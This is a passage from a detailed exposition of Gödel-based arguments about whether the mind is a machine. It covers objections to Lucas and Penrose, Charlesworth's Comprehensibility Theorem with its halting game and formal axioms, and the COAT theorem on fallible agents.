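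A second gap is that the mathematician may not know which machine she is. Paul Benacerraf raised this objection in 1967, and Gaifman developed it in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (2000). Gaifman calls a system "recognizably valid" if we can recognise it as a faithful formalisation of our own reasoning. No such system can capture all our mathematics, because we would infer that it is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. But a system too complicated for us to understand might still generate exactly the theorems that humans can prove.

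Suppose we came across that system as a program with millions of instructions, and it had proved every major theorem we know without error. We would probably come to believe that it was consistent. Gaifman replies that this belief would rest on empirical evidence, so it would not be mathematical reasoning that the program had missed. The same applies to a community of mathematicians who exchange proofs, since together they would amount to one large program. On this reading, Gödel's theorem limits self-knowledge. If a program produces our mathematical reasoning, we can never understand that program well enough to prove that it is consistent.

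Theorems by Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson confirm that this possibility is coherent. They concern a formal theory, which Koellner calls EAT, with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mathematician can prove. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction and refutes the claim that the mathematician can prove a particular machine equivalent to herself. But Reinhardt showed that one can consistently add to EAT the claim that some machine is equivalent to her, and Carlson showed that one can also add that she knows this. So she could know that she is a machine, as long as she does not know which one. No argument that uses only the assumptions of EAT can establish Lucas's conclusion, and it is hard to find an assumption in his argument that EAT leaves out.

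### Mathematicians who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the mathematician never errs. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies. He argued that when we notice a contradiction, we give something up instead of believing whatever we like, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement.

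That is a fair description of people, but it undermines step 2 of the argument. S contains all the logical consequences of what the mathematician accepts, whether or not she draws them. Charlesworth gives the example of someone who answers "false" when asked whether 18 + 25 = 43. If she also accepts the axioms of PA, her S is inconsistent and contains every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, even if all her other answers are correct.

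Professional mathematicians also make mistakes. Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem and another published in 1880 each lasted more than a decade before someone found the error. The theorem is true, but Kempe's proof relied on a false claim that, together with ordinary mathematics, implies every statement. In 1990 the logician Martin Davis pointed out that even specialists in logic had made such errors, since Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser had each proposed a serious system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent.

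Turing made the corresponding point about machines in 1947. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems show nothing about how much intelligence is possible "if a machine makes no pretence at infallibility". Lucas compares a fallible person with a machine that is not allowed to err, which gives the person an advantage.

One can try to repair the argument by replacing the mathematician with an idealised one, but then the argument is no longer about real mathematicians. The idealised mathematician of EAT knows every logical truth, and most of these have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Solomon Feferman, who edited Gödel's lecture for publication, objected to its "highly idealized concept of the human mind". According to Charlesworth, Feferman also questioned whether mathematicians pursue the truth solely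 by applying rules of inference to axioms. If they do not, treating a mind as a formal system is doubtful even if the mind makes no mistakes.

People also fail to believe some consequences of their beliefs when those beliefs are all true. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tried to derive a limit that applies even to such people. His argument concerns everything that follows from a person's beliefs in Peano arithmetic (PA). If a program can list the beliefs and they are consistent with PA, these consequences do not include an arithmetical sentence expressing their own consistency. This follows from Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's second theorem. Schwarz at first inferred that we cannot consistently believe that our mathematical beliefs are consistent.

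A reader replied in 2026 that someone might have a single mathematical belief, that 0 = 0, and also believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. She would be right, and she need not believe the long arithmetical sentence that expresses this consistency. Schwarz accepted that his argument had a gap. The remaining limit is on what follows from her beliefs when their consistency is expressed in arithmetic. It does not prevent her from believing, in ordinary words, that she is consistent.

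### A version of the liar paradox

The liar paradox comes from the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. In 1998 Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford charged that arguments like Penrose's reproduce this paradox. Consider the following sentence:

> No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true.

Suppose a human correctly proved the sentence "No human can correctly prove this sentence." The sentence would then be true, so no human could have proved it. This contradiction shows that no human can correctly prove the sentence. That is the sentence's content, so the sentence is true. But this reasoning looks like a correct proof that humans can follow, so it seems that a human can correctly prove the sentence after all.

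A Gödel sentence for S avoids this problem because "provable in S" has an exact definition, and the argument that the sentence is true relies on the consistency of S, so it is not a proof in S. But "correctly provable by a human" seems to cover every correct argument a human can give, including this one. LaForte, Hayes and Ford concluded that "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems" has no exact meaning that fully matches its informal use.

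The paradox can be stated without the words "this sentence". Schwarz adds a predicate K for "I know" to the language of PA, along with the principle that whatever I know is true. The method that produces Gödel sentences then gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬K(G), the claim that I do not know G. If I knew G, then G would be true, and I would not know it. So I do not know G, and therefore G is true. I have now derived G from premises that I seem to know, so I should know G, but I have just proved that I do not. The argument does not assume that I am a machine, or that I am not. It does assume, as Lucas does, that a person who follows a proof from known premises comes to know its conclusion.

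The objection is even more damaging to a newer argument, published by Penrose in 1994, that was meant to avoid having to know that one is consistent. Suppose that a system F proves exactly what I can prove. Since I prove only truths, F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it. But I have just proved that if I am F, this Gödel sentence is true. F proves everything I can prove, so it proves this conditional too. With its extra axiom, F′ then proves its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

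Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, identifies two principles that this reasoning needs: everything I can prove is true, and I can prove anything derived in this way. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown decades earlier that these principles contradict each other, given a little arithmetic, if "I can prove" is a predicate that applies to sentences containing it. The contradiction follows without the supposition that I am F, so deriving it does not refute that supposition.

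McCullough adds that Penrose hardly uses the assumption that F is computable. Any mathematical description of what a person finds unassailably true would lead to the same contradiction, so if the argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind. McCullough concludes that we cannot both be certain of our own soundness and understand our reasoning well enough to formalise it.

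EAT avoids the paradox by treating "can prove" like "not", as something placed in front of a sentence, rather than as a predicate of coded sentences, so the paradoxical G cannot be constructed. That is why Gödel's disjunction survives in EAT, although Penrose's newer argument cannot be stated there.

Gödel hoped to prove that the mind is not a machine, and he told the philosopher Hao Wang that resolving the paradoxes of concepts such as provability would yield a clear proof. Stern tried the most promising approach, treating truth as the only paradoxical concept and defining the principles of provability in terms of it. He found no consistent theory in which Penrose's newer argument works straightforwardly. He did find one in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but only because of a feature that Stern calls pathological.

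## Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

Lucas's argument assumed that a mathematician knows a formal system to be consistent. Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem has an explicit condition in place of that assumption. It concerns an agent A and a decider S, both of which may be fallible:

> If an agent A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of a program S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

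Here S is a program, and F is the formal system in which A writes its proofs. The phrases "correctly deduce", "correctness-related properties" and "capability" have exact definitions, which are easiest to understand from the game that motivates them.

### The halting game

Two players receive the text of a program that takes no input. Each may answer once, with "halts" or "does not halt", or stay silent. They have unlimited time but no outside help. A player wins by giving the right answer when the other gives the wrong one.

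A player that never answers is harder to score. Suppose one player is the simulator, a program that runs whatever program it receives and answers "halts" once that program stops. If it receives a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the simulator runs forever without signaling that it has given up. Since the game has no time limit, the other player cannot win just by waiting.

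Charlesworth therefore adds a tie-break rule. A player also wins by giving the right answer, proving that it is right, and proving that the opponent will not give the right answer. In the example, a player could answer "does not halt", present Wiles's proof, and then prove that the simulator never gives any answer except "halts". She can prove this because the simulator is a program whose text she can read.

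Whether a player has won the game depends on whether the answers and proofs are correct, even if people can't tell whether they are. Likewise, the theorem can be true of an agent without anyone knowing that the agent's proofs are correct.

### Why the informal argument is unsafe

Suppose one player is a decider S and the other is all living mathematicians. The mathematicians can work out and prove what S answers about any given program and whether S errs on it. Let the program in the game be S′, the diagonal program that does the opposite of whatever S answers about S′.

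If S errs on S′, the mathematicians can prove which answer it gave, so they give the other one and win. If S does not err, it must give no answer, because any answer would be wrong. S′ then waits forever for an answer and never halts. The mathematicians can prove this by the same argument, and they win by the tie-break rule.

Charlesworth presents an argument like this one to reject it. The argument depends on the concepts "human" and "correct proof", which have no mathematical definitions. The last step is the most dangerous because it counts the argument itself among the human proofs it is about. The same move leads to the version of the liar paradox about human proofs.

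The remedy is to treat proofs as mathematical objects. A player's proof must now be a formal proof in F, and the reasoning about what the player can prove takes place outside F. The definition of a player no longer mentions people, so the theorem applies to agents of any kind.

### Agents and their first answers

Charlesworth's agents are functions on natural numbers, and their inputs code five kinds of question about a decider S and a program P:

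- Halt?: does P halt?
- Correct?: does S avoid giving a wrong answer about P?
- Result?: what does S answer about P?
- Decision?: is S a decider at all?
- BreakTie?: can one prove that S will not give the right answer about P?

The coding can use powers of primes. For example, if S and P have codes s and p, then 2ᵖ × 3 can stand for the question of whether P halts, and 2ˢ × 3ᵖ × 5² can stand for the question of whether S avoids error on P.

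The agent's output encodes a list of sentences. The last sentence is the agent's answer, and the whole list is its attempted proof. An agent that has an answer but no proof can output a list containing only the answer. Because the answer is always the last sentence of the attempted proof, an agent cannot answer that a program halts while offering a proof that it does not.

People can change their answers, but a function has only one value for each input, so Charlesworth counts only the first official answer. A real agent, such as a person or a robot, receives the number of a question and gets no more input until it has written down that number followed immediately by its answer. If a mathematician answers on Monday that a program halts and on Tuesday that it does not, the function's value is Monday's answer.

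Charlesworth bans further input because a later question could contain the solution to the first. For example, the text of another program might include a number that happens to encode a proof settling the first question, and copying that proof would not count as deducing anything. In less formal applications, Charlesworth allows the agent other input as long as it contains no hint or solution.

Agents can be inconsistent even under the first-answer rule. As Charlesworth noted in 2019, a Turing machine typically has more than one code, and an agent may answer "halts" for one code and "does not halt" for another. The codes are different inputs, so the function can have different values for them.

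An agent can also be a team, but it must be the same team in both halves of the theorem. If some people need a computer to deduce the properties of S, it follows that the people and the computer together can do something that S cannot, but not that the people could do it alone.

### The formal system and its extra axioms

Charlesworth calls a formal system F adequate if it meets four conditions:

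- F includes the language, axioms and rules of PA.
- Every sentence of PA that F proves is true.
- A program can turn the formulas of F into numbers and back, and formulas of PA keep their usual codes.
- The axioms of F include a certain infinite set T of true sentences about diagonal programs.

The sentences in T combine H(P), the sentence that P halts, with five other formulas of PA:

- D(S): S is a decider.
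- HLT(S, P): S eventually stops when it receives the halting question about P. For a decider, this means that it answers.
- C(S, P): if S answers the question about P, the answer is right.
- B(S, P): if S answers the question about P, the answer is wrong.
- R(S, P, X): if S answers the question about P, the answer is X, where X is H(P) or ¬H(P).

If S gives no answer about P, then C(S, P) and B(S, P) are both true, because each only describes what happens if S answers. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but C and B refer only to the truth of sentences about halting, which PA can express.

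For each program S, the set T contains five axioms:

| Label | Axiom | Meaning when S is a decider |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | D(S) → (¬C(S, S′) → HLT(S, S′)) | If S errs on S′, it has given an answer. |
| T2 | D(S) → B(S, S′) | S never gives the right answer about S′. |
| T3 | D(S) → (C(S, S′) → ¬H(S′)) | If S makes no error on S′, then S′ never halts. |
| T4 | D(S) → (¬C(S, S′) → (R(S, S′, ¬H(S′)) → H(S′))) | If S wrongly answers "does not halt", S′ halts. |
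| T5 | D(S) → (¬C(S, S′) → (R(S, S′, H(S′)) → ¬H(S′))) | If S wrongly answers "halts", S′ never halts. |

All five follow from the lemma about diagonal programs. For T3, S can avoid an error on S′ only by giving no answer, and then S′ never halts.

The axioms replace the unsafe step in the informal argument, which assumed that the mathematicians could follow the reasoning about S′ because its author had just followed it. In the model, the results of that reasoning are axioms of F, so A only has to combine them with what it has proved about S, using modus ponens. Charlesworth wrote the axioms as nested implications so that each use of modus ponens removes one condition.

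The simplest adequate system is PA with T added. A program can list this system's theorems because it can construct S′, and hence the five axioms, from the text of any S. If every true sentence of PA is also taken as an axiom, no program can list the theorems. Allowing systems of this second kind leaves open whether agents are computable. If every proof had to lie in a system whose theorems a program could list, one program searching through those theorems could prove as much as any agent could.

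### The four parts of "correctly deduce"

An agent A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of a decider S if it meets four requirements, with all its proofs in F:

1. For every program P, when asked whether S avoids error on P, A gives a formal proof of C(S, P) or of ¬C(S, P).
2. For every program P, if F has a proof of R(S, P, H(P)) or of R(S, P, ¬H(P)), then A gives such a proof when asked for the result.
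3. When asked whether S is a decider, A gives a formal proof of D(S).
4. For every program P, A can also draw some simple conclusions. It starts from the axioms in T and from what it has proved about S and P under the first three parts. If at most three uses of modus ponens lead from these to a sentence saying whether P halts, A can give a proof of that sentence. The same applies to sentences about whether S answers the question about P, and about whether any such answer would be wrong.

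The simulator is a decider whose properties are easy to deduce. It answers "halts" only after its simulation of a program halts, so it never gives a wrong answer. The same argument works for every P and can be turned into a formal proof of C(S, P) for any particular P. The simulator never answers "does not halt", so R(S, P, H(P)) is also provable for every P, and D(S) is provable from how the simulator works. A simple program could fill in the code of P and print these proofs. Adding a few lines for the fourth part of the definition gives a computable agent that meets all of it.

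A can correctly deduce, in the theorem's sense, that S lacks A's capability if A can do two things for at least one program P. When asked whether P halts, A gives a formal proof of the right answer. When asked to break the tie, A gives a formal proof of B(S, P), which rules out a right answer from S. The conclusion would hold even if S settled millions of programs that A gets wrong, so it does not mean that A is better than S in general.

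### Proof of the theorem

Suppose that A meets the four requirements for S, and let P be the diagonal program S′. We have to show that A can prove both B(S, S′) and the right answer about S′.

The first proof uses modus ponens once. By part 3, A can prove D(S), and T2 is the axiom D(S) → B(S, S′), so A can derive B(S, S′). For this proof, A needs to know only that S is a decider. The rest of the hypothesis lets A work out what S′ itself does.

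By part 1, A can prove either C(S, S′) or ¬C(S, S′). In the first case, A has proved that S makes no error on S′. It can then continue as follows:

1. D(S), from part 3
2. D(S) → (C(S, S′) → ¬H(S′)), which is T3
3. C(S, S′) → ¬H(S′), from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens
4. C(S, S′), from part 1
5. ¬H(S′), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens

So two uses of modus ponens give a proof that S′ never halts. For example, the simulator's diagonal program starts a simulation of itself that never returns a result. The simulator gives no answer about this program, while A answers "does not halt" and proves it.

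In the second case, A has proved ¬C(S, S′), which states that S errs on S′. F proves only true arithmetical sentences, so S gives a wrong answer. Because its run is finite, PA can prove which answer S gives by following the run step by step. That proof exists in F, so part 2 guarantees that A can give one. A cannot prove that S gave the other answer, because that sentence is false.

If S answered "does not halt", A has proofs of D(S), ¬C(S, S′) and R(S, S′, ¬H(S′)), the three conditions of T4. A applies modus ponens once for each condition and derives H(S′), the sentence that S′ halts. If S answered "halts", A uses T5 in the same way to derive ¬H(S′).

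Adding a line to the simulator that makes it answer "does not halt" about its own diagonal program, S′, illustrates this case. The altered simulator can construct and recognise S′ because a program can obtain its own text. Its answer is wrong, because S′ halts when it receives the answer "does not halt". An agent can still prove for every program whether the altered simulator errs, since it errs only on S′, and the agent can identify that error and prove that S′ halts.

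In both cases, A can prove the right answer about S′ with at most three uses of modus ponens, and by part 4 it gives this proof when asked. A can also give the proof of B(S, S′), so it wins the game. The argument does not require A to be computable or to be right about programs unrelated to S.

### Programs that reproduce the agent's own answers

Let S be a program that reproduces A's answers to halting questions. If A could correctly deduce the correctness-related properties of S, then by the theorem A would give the right answer about S′, the diagonal program of S. S would give the same answer, so it would also be right. But no decider is right about its own diagonal program, so A cannot correctly deduce those properties of S.

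This corollary applies to any human or machine whose answers some program S reproduces. If the agent is uncomputable, no such S exists and the corollary does not apply. Charlesworth also covers uncomputable agents by adding Donald Knuth's criterion that fully understanding something requires expressing it as an algorithm. He concludes that no agent can meet a strict, deductive version of the ancient Greek challenge "know thyself".

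The corollary does not determine which of the four requirements an agent fails, and its implications for self-knowledge depend on which one it is. For example, an agent might answer no halting questions but be good at the other four kinds. A program S that loops forever on every halting question reproduces this agent's halting behavior exactly. The agent can easily prove that S is a decider, that S never errs, and that S′ therefore waits forever.

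This agent meets the first three parts of the definition for S, a program that reproduces the agent's halting answers. It fails only the fourth, because it gives no answer when asked whether S′ halts. If we change the agent to answer "does not halt", that answer is right, but S no longer reproduces the agent's answers. A program that reproduces the changed agent's answers has a different diagonal program, and the changed agent cannot be right about that one.

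So an agent can prove a great deal about a program that answers as it does, including facts that imply what S′ does. It fails only on the question of whether S′ halts, which it cannot answer correctly because S would have to give the same answer. Charlesworth calls what the theorem rules out "deductive self-comprehensibility", a name that suggests a broader failure of understanding than this example shows.

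### Assumptions that remain

The theorem still has three substantial assumptions. The first is that F proves no false sentence of arithmetic. Without it, A could prove that S′ halts when it does not, and the proof would not count as a correct deduction. This assumption restricts F rather than A, which may offer any number of invalid proofs, but the proofs A must get right are only as reliable as F.

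The second assumption, that S is a Turing machine, is needed because S′ has to contain the text of S. The theorem therefore cannot be used to compare two uncomputable agents. It can show that one person can do something another cannot only if some program reproduces the second person's answers.

The third assumption is that A is right about S. In 2019, Charlesworth described the Comprehensibility Theorem as what one can prove by placing "some limited correctness requirements" on the agent. In the 2014 article, Charlesworth explains that the requirements are limited because all of A's proofs unrelated to S may be wrong, even if there are infinitely many of them. Charlesworth adds that what A deduces about S must be correct for every input that affects the output of S, and for some S there are infinitely many such inputs.

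Part 4 requires A to answer only the halting question about S′ correctly, because S′ is the only program that the axioms in T connect with S. A may answer every other halting question wrongly and still meet the definition. But part 1 requires a correct proof about S for every program P, which is extremely demanding for some deciders.

### How strong the hypothesis is

A decider that answers "halts" to every question is about the simplest program one could write, and anyone can see exactly what it does. Its answer about P is right if P halts and wrong otherwise, so C(S, P) is true exactly when P halts. To meet part 1, A must therefore prove, for every program P, either that the decider is right and P halts, or that it is wrong and P does not halt. An agent that could do this could decide whether any program halts, so by Turing's theorem no computable agent meets the hypothesis for this decider.

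Under this definition, an uncomputable agent could give the wrong answer about whether a program halts for every program except S′. It would still have to prove the correct answer every time it was asked whether the decider is right about those same programs. The agent would count as fallible, even though its answers about the decider would provide a perfect solution to the halting problem.

The hypothesis also requires an F whose theorems no program can list. Suppose a program can list them, as it can for PA with T added. If F contained a proof of C(S, P) or ¬C(S, P) for every P, a program could solve the halting problem by searching for these proofs. F must therefore lack some of them, so no agent can meet the hypothesis, not even an uncomputable one that knows every arithmetical truth.

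The same difficulty arises for every decider that always answers. Another such decider runs a program for 1,000 steps and then guesses "does not halt". If A could determine whether each answer was right, we could run the decider, use A to check its answer and reverse the answer whenever A found an error. If A were computable, this procedure would solve the halting problem.

This construction shows which deciders a computable agent can judge. Suppose a computable agent A meets the hypothesis for a decider S. Running S and reversing the answers that A proves wrong gives a new decider that never errs. By the halting theorem, the new decider gives no answer for infinitely many programs, and these are exactly the programs for which S gives no answer. So a computable agent can meet the hypothesis only for a decider that gives no answer for infinitely many programs and whose errors the agent can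 recognise mechanically.

Such a decider can still be wrong infinitely often. For example, we can alter the simulator to answer "halts" for every program whose first instruction is an obvious infinite loop. A checker can identify those programs from their text and prove each of those answers wrong. On all other programs, the altered simulator answers correctly or gives no answer. A computable agent could therefore meet the theorem's hypothesis for this simulator, so the theorem applies to both a fallible decider and an agent that may be fallible about other matters.

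An agent using F also cannot judge certain deciders that never err. Suppose again that a program can list the theorems of F, and let S be the decider from the proof of Gödel's theorem, which runs a program while searching F for a proof that the program never halts. If F could prove that S makes no error on S′, then by T3 F could also prove that S′ never halts, which Gödel's argument rules out.

To judge this decider, A needs a stronger adequate system that can prove the search in F never gives a wrong answer. Lucas's argument had a gap here. Charlesworth's theorem is valid because it makes A's ability to prove such things a condition, but it does not show that human mathematicians, or anyone else, meet that condition.

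### Whether actual agents can meet it

Charlesworth addresses the strength of the hypothesis in the article's electronic supplement. Section ES11 discusses whether the definition of "correctly deduce" is unrealistically strong, and section ES3 discusses practical agents that he regards as satisfying the hypothesis. According to the article, there are good reasons to think that one of its examples, based on recent work by other researchers, satisfies it.

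The article mentions two tools from that line of work. One, described in 2006 and built by a team coordinated by Microsoft Research in Cambridge, finds proofs that some operating-system programs halt. The other, described in 2008 and built by a different team, finds proofs that some practical programs do not halt, including a controller for memory permissions. Neither tool produces formal proofs in a system like F, but Charlesworth thinks the theorem still applies to informal proofs that could in principle be written out formally.

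Part 1 covers every program, so success on some programs does not by itself satisfy it. A tool that proves halting for ten thousand drivers might still be unable to judge a given decider on the next driver. The easiest way to satisfy part 1 is with a general proof about S, like the argument that the simulator never gives a wrong answer.

Even then, no person or machine will write out infinitely many proofs. If the agent's function records only answers the agent actually gives, it has finitely many values and fails part 1 for every S. The hypothesis is realistic only if "can" refers to what the agent would answer if asked and given unlimited time and memory. The rules of the halting game allow this, but it still idealises the agent, though less than assuming it never makes mistakes.

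The proof of the theorem does not need most of what the hypothesis demands. It uses parts 1, 2 and 4 only when P is S′. Charlesworth writes that the correctness requirement on A could be greatly reduced, and refers to section ES10 of the supplement for the explanation. One reduction follows directly from the proof. It is enough for A to answer five questions correctly, one of each kind:

- Is S a decider?
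- Does S avoid error on S′?
- What does S answer about S′, if A can prove that?
- Does S′ halt?
- Can one prove that S will not be right about S′?

With this weaker hypothesis, a computable agent can handle the decider that always answers "halts". The agent runs the decider on S′, gets the answer "halts", and proves from the text that S′ reads this answer and loops forever. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the other programs. The decider that guesses after 1,000 steps is just as easy to handle, although its diagonal program halts. A person could also work out five answers by hand, so the idealisation about infinitely many proofs is no longer needed.

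The weaker theorem is also less surprising. C(S, S′) is true exactly when S gives no answer about S′, since any answer would be an error. An agent that can prove whether S errs on S′ can therefore prove whether S answers at all, and can then easily determine what S′ does. The weaker theorem is close to a restatement of the lemma about diagonal programs, with proofs added. Charlesworth's version uses the same core argument, but its hypothesis better fits the phrase "correctness-related properties of S" because it covers how S behaves on every program.

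The weaker hypothesis improves the corollary about self-simulation. Under the original hypothesis, a computable agent fails to "comprehend" even the decider that always answers "halts", so we learn little about self-knowledge from its failure with a program that reproduces its own answers. Under the weaker one, a computable agent can easily succeed with that decider, but no agent can succeed with a program that gives the same halting answers as the agent itself.

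## Gödel's 1951 claim restated for fallible agents

Gödel's disjunction, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, assumes a mathematician who never proves anything false. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, proved a version for agents that may make any number of mistakes, called the COAT theorem ("Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth"). Computationalism is the view that the mind works by computation, so a program could in principle do what the mind does.

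Gödel's argument doesn't work for a reasoner that makes mistakes, because it treats the reasoner as a formal system, in which a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Charlesworth avoids this problem by modelling the reasoner as a function from questions to answers, as in the Comprehensibility Theorem.

### An agent that calls everything true

The obvious way to restate Gödel's claim is to show the agent one statement at a time and ask whether it is true. The theorem would then be that at least one of these holds:

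- No software reproduces the agent's answers.
- There is a true statement about halting that the agent, when asked, does not call true.

We can attempt a proof by supposing that both claims are false. Then some program S reproduces the agent's answers and labels every true halting statement true. For any program P, either H(P) ("P halts") or ¬H(P) is true, so we can run S on both statements and see which one it labels true. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

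The mistake is to assume that S calls only one of the two statements true. An agent that calls every statement true is a counterexample to the theorem. A very short program reproduces its answers, and the agent calls every true statement true. Both claims are false for this agent, so the theorem is false in this form and a better proof would not fix it.

Charlesworth rejects requiring the agent to support each verdict with a formal proof for S to check, because the model is meant to allow formal systems whose proofs no program can check.

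We could instead repair the claim by also counting false statements that the agent calls true. The agent that calls everything true is then wrong about H(P) whenever P runs forever. No program classifies every halting statement correctly, so the amended claim is a theorem. But it is further from what Gödel said, because his second alternative was about truths that the mind cannot reach, and an agent can accept a falsehood without missing any truth.

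### Two answers in one question

Charlesworth solves this by putting both statements into a single question. The agent receives a code for P, with a tag marking a halting question, and must choose between H(P) and ¬H(P). It may add a proof. Any output in another form counts as no answer, so the agent can no longer reply "true" to everything. Always choosing H(P) would make it wrong about every program that runs forever, and always choosing ¬H(P) would make it wrong about every program that halts.

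The question must also fix one particular code for P, because an inconsistent agent may answer differently when the same program arrives under another number. A question with its code fixed is called a specific halting problem. In slightly simplified form, the theorem is:

For any agent A, either no software reproduces A's answers, or there is a specific halting problem for which A cannot choose the true statement, or both. Given any decider that reproduces A's answers, a program can compute such a halting problem.

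To prove the first part, suppose that 1 and 2 are both false. Then some program S reproduces A's answers and chooses the true statement for every program P. We could therefore find out whether any P halts by running S and reading its choice, but Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

The last part follows from the lemma about diagonal programs. We can compute from the decider S a program S′ that does the opposite of whatever S answers about S′. S therefore gives either a wrong answer about S′ or no answer. A gives the same answers as S, so A does not choose the true statement either. The same argument proves the first part if we first make S loop forever whenever its output would have the wrong form.

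Charlesworth compares S′ with Con(S), the sentence that Gödel's second theorem provides for each formal system S. In both cases there is a recipe for finding a particular example, not just a proof that one exists. But Gödel's recipe produces the true sentence if the system is consistent, whereas the COAT theorem's recipe produces two sentences without indicating which is true.

No program could always pick the true one. Given any program R, let S be a decider that runs R and, if R halts, answers "does not halt" to every question. Then S′ halts exactly when R halts. A program that could tell, for every decider S, whether S′ halts would therefore solve the halting problem.

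### How much of Gödel's claim survives

Assertion 2 is false only for an agent that is right about every program. The first part of the COAT theorem therefore amounts to Turing's theorem that no agent is both computable and right about every program. In 2019, Charlesworth acknowledged that the proof follows easily from Turing's theorem and described the result as a recasting that needs no new theorems in computability theory.

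The theorem allows fallible agents, but its first part implies little about them. Someone who answers one halting question wrongly satisfies assertion 2, so the theorem does not constrain whether software could reproduce her answers. Only an agent that is right about every program has to satisfy assertion 1. The last part is more informative about fallible agents because it identifies a question that a computable agent gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

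The word "cannot" in assertion 2 is also stronger than what the theorem proves. The agent is a fixed function, so "A cannot choose the true statement" means only that the function has some other value, or none, for that question. Charlesworth concludes that an example AI system that uses pseudorandom numbers has zero probability of answering its question correctly. This is correct if S includes the seed, the number used to generate the pseudorandom sequence. With a different seed, the system may be a different function with a different diagonal program, and it may answer the original question correctly.

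"Absolute" also means something different in the COAT theorem than it did for Gödel. He called a problem absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind can conceive would settle it. In the COAT theorem, the word describes the truth of the missed statement, which holds without any further hypothesis, as 0 + 0 = 0 does. A theorem of geometry, by contrast, holds only if the axioms do. The COAT theorem does not imply that anyone else must miss the same truth.

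A second agent may find it easy to tell whether S′ halts. If A answers "halts" about S′, the second agent can run S, see that answer and deduce that S′ loops. If A gives no answer, the second agent needs a proof that S will never answer. Such a proof may be hard to find, but the theorem does not rule it out. The second agent can also be right about S′ without understanding anything, by always answering "does not halt".

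A may still recognise the missed truth in another form. Charlesworth grants that A might call the statement true if asked about it alone, and therefore describes A as lacking full "mastery" of it. A might also be right about a different program that does the same thing. For example, let Q be a program that ignores its own input and runs S′ on the question about S′, so that Q halts if and only if S′ halts. Let S answer "does not halt" about Q and "halts" about every other program. S can recognise Q because a program can obtain its own text, from which S can construct S′ and then Q. S answers "halts" about S′, so S′ loops, and so does Q. S is therefore wrong about S′ and right about Q.

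### Agents that answer finitely many questions

Charlesworth objects to Gödel's phrase "infinitely surpasses" because it can suggest that people reason about infinitely many truths. The COAT theorem applies even to agents that answer only finitely many halting questions, or none. One example in the 2019 paper is a rock, which never produces output. A program that loops forever reproduces the rock's behavior, so assertion 1 is false for the rock and assertion 2 is true.

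People also answer only finitely many questions. Someone who answered one per second for 100 years would answer about 3.2 billion. A program could store those questions and answers in a table, look up each question it receives, and loop forever if the question is not there. It would reproduce that person's answers exactly. If the function records only the answers people actually give, assertion 1 is false for everyone who has ever lived, whether or not the mind works by computation. This doesn't show that a program could do the thinking that produced those answers.

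Assertion 2 is then true simply because she left almost every question unanswered. The theorem's recipe gives a program S′ whose text contains the whole table, so S′ is longer than all the questions she answered put together and can't be one of the programs in the table. S therefore gives no answer about S′, and S′ runs forever. The truth she cannot master is that S′ never halts, and the only reason is that she never answered a question about it.

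The same problem affects an example about chess. Charlesworth argues that if no program could reproduce a grandmaster's choice of moves, no program could accurately simulate the grandmaster's decision making. That inference is correct, but ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so a program could reproduce the choices from a table. The article also considers chess on boards of any size, which has infinitely many positions, but a grandmaster would see only finitely many of them in a lifetime.

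Genuine randomness in the brain would not make assertion 1 hold either, because a table can reproduce the finitely many answers a person has given. Charlesworth suggests that it would, if the person's answers depended on that randomness in a way that no program could imitate.

Assertion 1 becomes a serious question again if the function records what a person *would* answer given unlimited time and memory. The Comprehensibility Theorem needs the same idealisation. But the COAT theorem was partly meant to avoid idealising people, and the idealisation assumes that a person would have a definite answer even to a question too long to read in a lifetime.

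### Knuth's criterion and self-comprehension

In the 2019 paper, Charlesworth used the theorem to argue that human cognition can never fully comprehend its own inputs and outputs. The argument needs a premise from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1973 that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer by expressing it as an algorithm. His example was linguists who thought they understood languages until they tried to explain them. Rapaport (2010), in *Understanding by Teaching (a Computer)*, quotes a version that requires only that one *can* teach it.

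Knuth was explaining why computer science is good preparation for other subjects. In 2014, Charlesworth turned the remark into a stricter principle, Knuth's Thesis. It requires anyone who fully understands a physical phenomenon to be able to make deductions about an existing program that accurately simulates it. The 2014 article took no position on whether the thesis is true. The 2019 argument applies a similar criterion to any entity E, such as a person or a team:

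- If no program reproduces E's answers, nobody can express E's behavior as an algorithm, so nobody fully comprehends E.
- If some program S does reproduce them, there is a truth about S′, a variant of S, that E cannot master, so E does not fully comprehend E.

Either way, E does not fully comprehend itself. Charlesworth applies this to any finite group of people, including one that contains specialists and uses computers. The group could not master an AI system that accurately simulated the group, even if an infallible intelligence supplied the software.

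The COAT theorem contributes only E's failure to answer the question about S′ correctly. The first case depends entirely on Knuth's criterion, which is doubtful for things that no program can reproduce. For example, no program computes the function that answers every halting question correctly, but one sentence defines it exactly and mathematicians have proved a great deal about it. If coin tosses are genuinely random, we should not expect any program to reproduce an endless sequence of them either. But someone who knows that the tosses are independent and that each has an even chance of heads may understand all there is to understand about the sequence.

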